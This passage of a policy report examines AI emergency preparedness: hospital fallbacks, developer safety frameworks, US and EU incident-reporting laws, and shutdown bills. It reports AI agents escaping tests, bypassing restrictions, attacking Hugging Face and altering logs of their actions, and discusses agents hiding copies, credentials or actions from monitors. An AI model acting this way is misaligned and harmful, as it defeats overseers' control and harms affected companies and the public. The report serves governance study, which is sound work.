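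Priority access would help a utility keep using a working model when the developer has to ration computing power, but it would not help if the model's forecasts were wrong.

### Who prepares what, and whether the substitute will work

It makes sense to give each duty to whoever can carry it out most easily. Only the developer can keep an earlier version running and tell every customer at once what the fault is and which versions it affects. A hospital is better placed to store paper forms, train staff and decide which treatments can wait. The company that supplies the hospital's software has to pass on warnings within minutes and make sure its product still works with the earlier version. *AI Security Priorities* recommends separate playbooks for providers, deployers and regulators, which would help only if their instructions are consistent with one another.

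The emergency exception that O'Brien and colleagues want in contracts needs conditions. If the clause is too generous to the developer, hospitals would bear the whole cost and the developer would have little reason to keep an old version ready. A fairer clause might protect the developer only if it had maintained the agreed fallback and given as much warning as the emergency allowed.

The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, already includes supplier risk and operational resilience in its framework for examining banks that use AI, so examiners can ask a bank what it would do if its supplier's model failed. A large bank can probably afford a second supplier, but a rural hospital or small school district may not. Several such institutions could share a backup contract, as long as the supplier hasn't promised the same spare capacity to everyone.

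Limited computing capacity restricts how much work can move to a backup model. Suppose two models each serve 500 hospitals, and each provider has 20 per cent more computing power than it normally uses. If one model fails, the other can take on only a fifth of the displaced work. That might be enough if medication checks and emergency translation make up 15 per cent of the load and hospitals have agreed to move only those tasks, but not if every hospital's note-drafting software switches over automatically. Hospitals therefore have to agree on the priority uses before an emergency, and the software has to enforce that agreement.

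A substitute may also share the original flaw. Two products with different names can run on the same model, and models from different developers may have learned from the same mistaken reference text. The quickest check is to give the substitute the exact requests that produced the wrong doses. Staff can rule it out within minutes if it repeats the error. A correct answer gives some reassurance, but the substitute may make other mistakes, so a pharmacist should still check its work. The test requires the hospital or supplier to have saved the original requests.

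For some tasks, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues note that it may be safer to limit AI's role than to rely on a backup, and give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as an extreme case. A hospital could apply a milder version by not giving AI any urgent task that its staff could no longer do themselves.

### What developers have promised

Customers can find few of these details in developers' public policies. In 2024, Tech Policy Press found no clear, detailed plan for emergencies after a model's release in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. SaferAI's December 2025 assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

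NVIDIA scored highest on escalation and incident procedures, with 75 per cent, partly because it promised regular safety drills. Anthropic, xAI and G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped write, each scored 50 per cent. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10 per cent or less. NVIDIA's lead may not mean much for hospitals, because SaferAI does not count it among the five leading model developers. SaferAI also notes that companies outside that group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

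The companies were much clearer about releasing models than about stopping them. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but none scored above 50 per cent for committing to halt development if safeguards fall short. OpenAI promised to halt development at a critical level of capability but did not address models already in use. Anthropic mentioned withdrawing a model as a last resort. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

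Some companies have since weakened their promises. In February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but the August version of its policy, which SaferAI scored, says only that it may do so. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the May 2025 policy that SaferAI had scored and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, publicly explaining its reasons at length. OpenAI's additions after the July attack are more specific about who may pause a test and how quickly, but they mostly concern its internal work.

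A hospital that relied on these published promises would not know how long an older version would stay available or how much warning to expect. It would need a contract that specified both.

### Before the model comes back

A developer should restart a model only after removing the cause of the fault as well as its visible effects. *SoK* lists what responders in critical infrastructure may have to investigate besides the model itself, including prompts, data sources, tool permissions and the authority to make decisions. For example, a repaired model that still reads a corrupted drug database will go on recommending wrong doses. If an agent caused the incident, staff also have to look for anything it left behind, such as hidden notes, spare credentials or copies of itself. Gruetzemacher describes an extreme case in which a contained system has hidden copies on consumer devices, ready to start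 again when the restrictions end.

The developer then has to test for the original fault, and rare faults need many tests. If the model gave a wrong dose in one of every 200 drafts, a repaired version would have to produce 598 correct drafts in a row before staff could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate had fallen. For a fault that appeared once in 10,000 drafts, it would have to produce about 30,000. The developer can run these tests on past orders without involving a patient. The tests should include the requests that first went wrong and check that the repair hasn't damaged something else, such as allergy warnings.

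People outside the company should see the results, since insiders have the most to gain from a restart. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that outsiders could certify the repair, or that a model could stay off until an independent review approves its return. They compare this with AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trials, where an independent board could recommend restarting, staying stopped or resuming slowly, and regulators in several countries had to agree. They admit the process was cumbersome. A developer could save time by choosing its reviewers beforehand. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* similarly recommends vetting outside experts who can help during an emergency.

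The developer should restore the model gradually. Gruetzemacher recommends a "safe mode" for diagnostics until staff have verified that the threat is gone. For the dosing tool, the developer might restore note drafting first, then dose recommendations at a few hospitals where pharmacists check every order. The developer should also set a lower trigger for stopping the model than it did the first time, because a single matching error would now be strong evidence that the repair had failed.

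Each hospital also has to decide when it is ready to resume using the model, whatever the developer says about it. Staff will have recorded new prescriptions and allergies on paper during the interruption, and they need to enter these in the main records before the tool starts using those records again. Otherwise, even a model that works correctly could recommend penicillin to a patient whose newly discovered allergy is recorded only on paper.

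## What the law requires developers to plan and report

The laws written for frontier AI developers require a company to document how it handles dangerous incidents and to report them to the government when they happen. A developer could do both without ever telling a hospital that its model was recommending wrong doses. The laws also don't require the fallbacks and notice periods a hospital needs, so the hospital has to put those in a contract.

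### Four laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and its code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Response plan | Developers with revenue over $500 million publish a framework that covers responding to critical safety incidents | As in California | As in California | The code asks for a safety framework and for staff responsible for the response |
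| Reportable incident | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | As in New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
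| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
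| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

In the 24-hour cases, the developer tells whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police.

The state laws are similar. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, and Illinois then became the third state to use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The biggest difference is the deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among New York's marked departures from California's law. The table takes the Illinois penalties and dates from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so later amendments could have changed them. The deadlines match those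 in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

The framework that the three states require must cover ten subjects, only one of which is identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. None of the states requires an emergency plan by name. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the company handles each subject, while the Illinois bill calls for a description of how the company approaches them. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company could probably comply with a few paragraphs on incidents, without holding a drill or naming anyone authorized to shut a model down.

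The company must then follow the framework it has published. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a large developer that breaks its own framework risks the same penalty as one that fails to report an incident, and only California's attorney general can bring the case. A hospital can therefore rely more on a published promise than on the voluntary policies that companies have been free to weaken. The company's lawyers also have a reason to keep the incident section vague, because the state could enforce a specific promise, such as warning customers within an hour.

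The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would risk a fine of up to $600 million for breaching the EU's rules, and up to $1 million for a violation in California. An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large ones.

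### What counts as an incident in the three states

The three laws define a critical safety incident identically. It can be any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or damage exceeds $1 billion, because a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
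- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The hypothetical tenfold dose fits none of these. Even if the dose killed 60 patients, the model would have done its assigned task badly without anyone losing control of it. The 24-hour deadline would not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

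Late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of reportable incidents to cases of actual harm, according to the Assembly analysis. A developer that discovers its model weights were stolen therefore does not have to tell California until someone is hurt, which may be months after the theft.

The deadlines also start late. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois start when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company with poor monitoring can take months to reach that point without missing a deadline. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about the incident in early October. A nuclear plant's 15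 minutes, by contrast, start when the readings are available.

The report can be very short. California's reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require developers to say which customers are affected, which version of the model caused the incident or whether the danger has passed. An emergency agency would need all of that information before it could help anyone.

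Members of the public can also file reports, so a hospital or a victim such as Hugging Face could alert the state directly. The state must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

Outsiders will learn little from either kind of report. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even the copies sent to California's legislature and governor may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. California will publish an anonymised summary every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

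### The EU's separate rules for models and for high-risk uses

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into days:

| What the model led to | First report |
|---|---|
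| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. This suits an emergency better than the state laws do, because a company can report before it understands the cause and add the explanation later. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it still has to satisfy the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

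The wrong doses would have to be reported if they seriously harmed even one patient. But a deadline of 10 or 15 days is much too late to protect the next patient, and the report goes to the AI Office, not to the other hospitals.

A second set of EU rules covers high-risk uses. It applies mainly to the supplier of the finished system, which may be a hospital software company using another developer's model. In infrastructure, the rules cover AI safety components used to run roads, critical digital services, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. In education, they cover systems that decide admissions, assess learning or watch for cheating. In essential services, they cover decisions on public benefits and credit, pricing of life and health insurance, and triage of emergency calls and patients. A model that forecasts electricity demand or drafts clinical notes would probably not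 be covered.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Under the original Act, those products included medical devices.

Once the rules apply, suppliers will have to monitor their systems after sale, correct or withdraw faulty ones and inform the organisations that use them. They will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. The organisations using the systems will have to keep logs for at least six months and stop using a system that they have reason to think is dangerous. The closest the Act comes to requiring a continuity plan is to mention backup or fail-safe plans as one optional way to make a high-risk system robust.

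### Three incidents under these rules

**The Hugging Face intrusion.** SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July 2026, and Californian officials said the intrusion did not meet its reporting threshold. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reached a similar but less certain conclusion. Three of the law's four categories require physical harm or enormous losses, and the attack caused neither. The fourth covers deception. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they might have been using every available means to finish the task, and Arnold and Llerena saw no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they did. The category excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion arguably didn't apply. The hardest condition to meet was a materially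 higher catastrophic risk, since the harm was so far from 50 casualties or $1 billion.

After Arnold and Llerena wrote, METR reported that some agents had altered the records of their actions, which strengthens the case that deception occurred. The last condition is still open to argument. Hundreds of agents attacking a company without instructions looks like evidence of greater risk, but almost any gain in hacking skill could also count as evidence. The legal test also requires the developer to settle these points before it reports, even though a report is supposed to help settle them.

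California took legal action against OpenAI even though the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported, and sued it in November. He alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

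*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, but only if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so it might have led to much the same argument. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53.

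OpenAI notified authorities in Europe. The EU's duties apply to models on the market, so it is doubtful that they covered the unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market and took part in the attack. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so the code's five-day deadline would have been 25 July. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for missing it, because its power to issue fines began on 2 August.

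Suppose a developer withdraws a faulty model, and staff at a hundred hospitals write their notes by hand for three weeks. They postpone thousands of appointments, but nobody is hurt. No state law would require a report. Losses above $1 billion would not change that, because the model had not helped with a weapon, committed anything like a crime or evaded control.

Under the EU's test, a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A three-week outage is serious, but arguably not irreversible if the service comes back. European hospitals might have to report the outage themselves under NIS2, the cybersecurity directive. The authorities could then receive dozens of reports from hospitals that don't know the cause, without any report from the developer, which does know it.

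**A tutoring error that affects many pupils.** Suppose the hypothetical tutor that teaches negative numbers wrongly for a year has 50,000 pupils. The state laws would again not apply, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models would apply only if the errors broke a law that protects fundamental rights, for example by disadvantaging pupils of one ethnic group.

The EU's high-risk rules could help from December 2027. They cover systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including those that use the results to steer teaching, so they would probably apply to a tutor that marks work and picks the next lesson, but probably not to one that only explains things. A covered supplier would have to correct the fault and tell the schools, even if the error was not a reportable incident. That duty matters more to these pupils than a report to a regulator, because someone has to decide which lessons to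 repeat.

### Near misses and the risk of overload

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends seven reforms to the state and EU rules. Two of them would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) had already defined incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

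Hoefer makes the usual argument for reporting near misses, which is that a collection of them shows what keeps almost failing, while an accident shows what failed once. If OpenAI had been required to report its May and June warnings, someone outside the company could have asked why the tests were still running. For that to happen, the agency would have had to read and understand the reports within about two weeks, which is a lot to expect of a new state office.

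The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, wants to keep near misses out of mandatory reporting. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that broad definitions would make serious cases harder to pick out from minor ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It prefers to handle early warnings through voluntary sharing, where companies speak more freely because they don't expect a penalty. It also warns that companies would share less if joining such an exchange exposed them to reporting duties.

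The Forum runs an exchange of this kind. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to their models, and dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies in its first year.

Outsiders can't easily judge that record because the brief doesn't describe any of the improvements. More than a year after the agreement, agents escaped from test environments at several member companies in the same summer. Sharing may have prevented worse incidents, or the companies may not have shared the warnings that mattered. The exchange also didn't include Hugging Face, and it doesn't include hospitals. The Forum's argument could still be right, but there is reason to ask for evidence because the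 Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports.

Whether near-miss reports would overload the analysts who read them depends on how the rule defines a near miss. An agent may try a blocked connection thousands of times a day, and nobody needs a report on each attempt. A rule could cover only events in which a single remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented an incident. If this produced 2,000 reports a year and each took an analyst three hours, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about four full-time staff. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, handles roughly 100,000 reports a year, mostly from pilots and other aviation workers. Recruiting four people who understand AI agents well enough may be harder than funding their salaries.

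Arnold and Llerena suggest two ways to reduce the burden of reporting. Developers could report less urgent events periodically, in anonymised or combined form, much as drug companies put minor side effects into quarterly reports. During an emergency, they could send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with it. Reporting in two stages would also address another of the Forum's concerns, that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the form is written as though the company has already found the cause.

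The US electricity industry must report attempted intrusions, which is a precedent for requiring AI developers to report near misses. The argument for such a rule is stronger after July because the most serious known AI escape fell below California's reporting threshold.

A developer that operates everywhere will have to file under several sets of rules. All three state laws let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. The federal government may also create a process for developers to report incidents. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the War Department, in charge of designing it. The Forum adds that an agency able to receive reports isn't necessarily able to act on them, so whoever runs the process will also need staff and procedures to respond.

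### Safe harbours and legal exposure

A useful incident report explains what failed, when staff noticed and what they knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The conflict between reporting fully and avoiding liability is especially clear in Illinois, where developers must send their reports to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them for penalties. OpenAI's experience may also discourage other developers from disclosing their failures. It published a long account of its own in August, and California had sued it by November.

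GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the policy research institute IAPS, suggested protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith.

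Protecting reports could let a company escape the consequences of negligence by confessing to it, leaving a victim like Hugging Face to absorb the losses. Aviation limits this risk by restricting the protection. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's reporting system within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, but not if the event was a crime or an accident. After a crash, US law bars the official investigators' report from lawsuits for damages, but the people suing can still use the underlying facts.

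An AI rule could similarly keep the developer's report out of court while still letting the court order the company to hand over its logs and emails. Regulators could also specify, as in the US drug rules, that a report is not an admission of fault. These measures would remove much of the legal reason not to report, without taking away anyone's right to compensation. They would do less to prevent bad publicity, which may worry a company more.

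### Investigations, evidence and leaked details

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither California nor the EU required such an investigation in July. METR investigated only by invitation, and its remit did not cover OpenAI's internal response. An investigator with legal powers could have asked why staff let the June test continue. Arnold and Llerena list other questions an agency might need to answer, including whether the test instructions pushed the agents towards cheating and what the company would do before restarting the model.

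Companies can reasonably object that investigators would see trade secrets and unrepaired weaknesses. The Illinois bill addresses this concern for the yearly audits it requires from 2028. A developer must show auditors everything they reasonably need, but may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These audits check whether the company follows its framework and how good its internal controls are, while an investigation would have to find out why a particular emergency happened. Strict limits on notes would make that harder if investigators had to reconstruct the actions of hundreds of agents.

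GovAI also proposes specifying what data developers must preserve as evidence. The state laws require companies to keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but the laws' incident sections don't mention agents' logs. Keeping everything would be expensive, and hospital logs may contain patients' records, so the rule would need to limit how long companies store the logs and who can see them.

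The other proposal is to trace agents more reliably to whoever runs them. If investigators had had a register of the addresses that developers use for testing, Hugging Face might have learned within hours whose server the attack came from. The register would help less with agents that work through other companies' services, as some did in July. Attackers would also want to see it, so access would have to be tightly restricted.

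GovAI's remaining reform would make developers plan how to fix each failure, have someone check that they did it, and spread the lessons across the industry. However, a detailed account of an escape could show others how to repeat it. The state laws address this risk mainly through secrecy, which can go too far. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' summaries about internal use of their models, although federal agencies may be better able to judge them. New York lets its office share both these summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, while the Illinois bill expressly allows this only for incident reports.

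Software companies usually handle the same problem by telling the maker of the faulty product first and publishing the details once a repair is available. Regulators could do the same with AI incidents, and send anyone at immediate risk an early warning that leaves out how to reproduce the incident. In July the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI had not written. The software's maker therefore needed the details immediately, and its other customers needed to know that a repair was urgent.

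## What governments could do in an AI emergency

When a developer reports an incident, the office that receives the report may have no power to act on it. Governments can coordinate the response and warn the public, as they would in a flood, and several have begun to plan for this. They might also order a company to restrict or switch off a model. Few governments have a law written for that purpose, but in June 2026 the United States used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

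### National plans

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

In September 2025, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued more practical guidance. The guidance sorts incidents involving generative AI into ten categories, such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, and grades them at four levels of severity. Chinese emergency law also has four grades for other disasters, and the grade helps decide which level of government takes charge.

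The guidance follows the law's four phases. In the hypothetical case of the tenfold doses, the provider would prepare before anything went wrong (prevention and preparedness) and check the model's inputs and outputs automatically (monitoring and early warning). It would contain the error once someone found it (response and rescue), then restore the service and assess its performance (recovery and reconstruction).

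The study of China's system finds that preparedness is still underdeveloped. Existing rules require safety assessments before release, but they mostly target harmful content and security flaws, not catastrophes. The study recommends that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it did not publish the results, so outside emergency planners can't use them.

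The United States has assigned tasks but has not settled who would be in command. Besides NIST's work on standards, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for CISA to revise the government's cyber response playbooks to cover AI. On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. It is unclear what penalty a company would face for ignoring the task force's demand to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour.

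Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has been missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. The concern is reasonable, because CISA already runs exercises with those operators and receives their incident reports. CISA is still working on AI, and it helped write the October guidance on control incidents. But in an emergency, a utility might not know whether to call CISA or the task force.

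Advocates in Australia have proposed a national AI crisis plan. The country's crisis management framework names a lead minister and agency for each main kind of hazard, so the plan would have to settle who leads when an AI failure is also a health emergency or a power cut. A health ministry knows which hospitals are in trouble, but a technology or security agency is more likely to have contacts at the AI developer.

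### How prepared countries are

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, published the broadest comparison, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, in November 2026. The report assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. The approximate country counts below are calculated from the shares it published.

| Capability | Share with "relatively stable" arrangements | Number of countries |
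|---|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds | 16 |
| Responding to incidents, coordinating, recovering and reviewing | About 40% | 10 |
| Cross-border warnings, shared cases and joint exercises | Under 30% | 7 at most |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter | 6 |
| Limiting what deployed systems can do | About a fifth | 5 |

Countries seem better at noticing trouble than at dealing with it, as OpenAI was in June.

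These figures don't show how many countries have an AI emergency plan or have rehearsed one. The assessment combines exercises, warnings and shared cases in a single measure, so a country might score well without having held an exercise. The assessment would also miss any plan a government keeps secret. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and those countries scored better overall, so the world is probably less prepared than the sample.

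### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. It offered Mythos 5 to only a few customers because of that model's hacking ability. On Thursday, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the White House that users might be able to get round Fable's safeguards, according to the Politico article *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). A person familiar with the discussions said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

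Officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. On Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order probably covered employees because US export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, 2026).

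The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reasons for the order. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the weaknesses had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and said the order did not specify any national security concern (AP, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order for the government to vet advanced models before release, though developers could decline.

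*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The models had been off for 19 days.

Little is known about how the withdrawal affected users. Press coverage focused on the politics, and no hospital, school or utility is known to have lost an essential service. This is unsurprising because Fable had been public for three days, too short a time for most organisations to build it into their work. The order also named only two models, so customers could still use Anthropic's older ones. The episode is therefore weak evidence of the harm that withdrawing a model would cause if hospitals had used it for a year.

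The order shows how a limited restriction can become a total one. The government wanted to exclude one group of users, but Anthropic had no working way to block only that group. A developer that can't tell hospitals from other customers would have the same problem if a regulator told it to suspend medical use.

### From evidence to appeal

Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A law written for emergencies would need to specify what evidence justifies an order, who issues it, whom it binds, how long it lasts and how to challenge it. Two current proposals would specify some of these things.

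| | Export controls of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (a bill in Congress) | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | National security concerns that the order did not specify | A finding that a "covered incident" has occurred | A dangerous system that its developer refuses to contain |
| Who orders | The Commerce Department | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | State officials |
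| Who must obey | Anthropic | Large commercial providers of very expensive systems | AI developers |
| Duration | Until the government lifted them, 19 days later | No time limit | For lawmakers to decide |
| Appeal | Little scope for ordinary court review | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days | For lawmakers to decide |

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Lawmakers designed this power mainly to enforce the AI Act, so it may be too slow for an emergency that lasts a few hours.

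### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security would act through the director of CISA, so CISA, which is not on the president's task force, would run the shutdown system.

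An order would require one of four kinds of covered incident:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- The system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

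The tenfold doses would qualify once ten patients had died from them. Until then, the secretary could act only if the case also fell into another category. California's SB 53 would not count these deaths at all.

The bill covers a system if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and if its provider offers it commercially to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A software supplier that builds a frontier model into its own product could also be covered if it earned that much.

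An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The secretary could make a company block certain accounts, stop the model from producing answers or shut it down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators, and, where practicable, tell users such as hospitals how the order affects them. It would also have to confirm that it had complied, and officials would verify this, for example through an inspection.

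A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. A company that petitioned at the last moment could therefore be under the order for a week before getting its first answer. The bill would not require it to wait that long before going to court.

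A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine would be substantial but might not always be enough to make it comply. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

The bill might not have covered either of the events of summer 2026. Fable 5 had no revenue in 2025, and weak safeguards are not a covered incident. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a mostly unreleased model, and the bill excludes structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. A lawyer could argue that it stopped being a test once the agents were attacking a real company. Homeland Security could also widen some definitions by rule, but not the list of covered incidents.

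The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, is mainly about oversight but could limit what states do. As introduced, it would stop them from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These restrictions don't mention shutdown powers, though a state would need reports and audits to know when to use one. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. The revised text had not appeared when Broadband Breakfast wrote about it a week later.

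### California's change of course

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully. Before shutting down a model, a developer would have had to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026. Developers would have kept control of the shutdown, although the attorney general could have gone to court.

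Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it would curtail innovation, as CalMatters reported. He also objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. That was a fair point, since a small model that recommends drug doses may need a shutdown plan more than a large one that writes advertisements. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, as the California State Assembly noted in its analysis.

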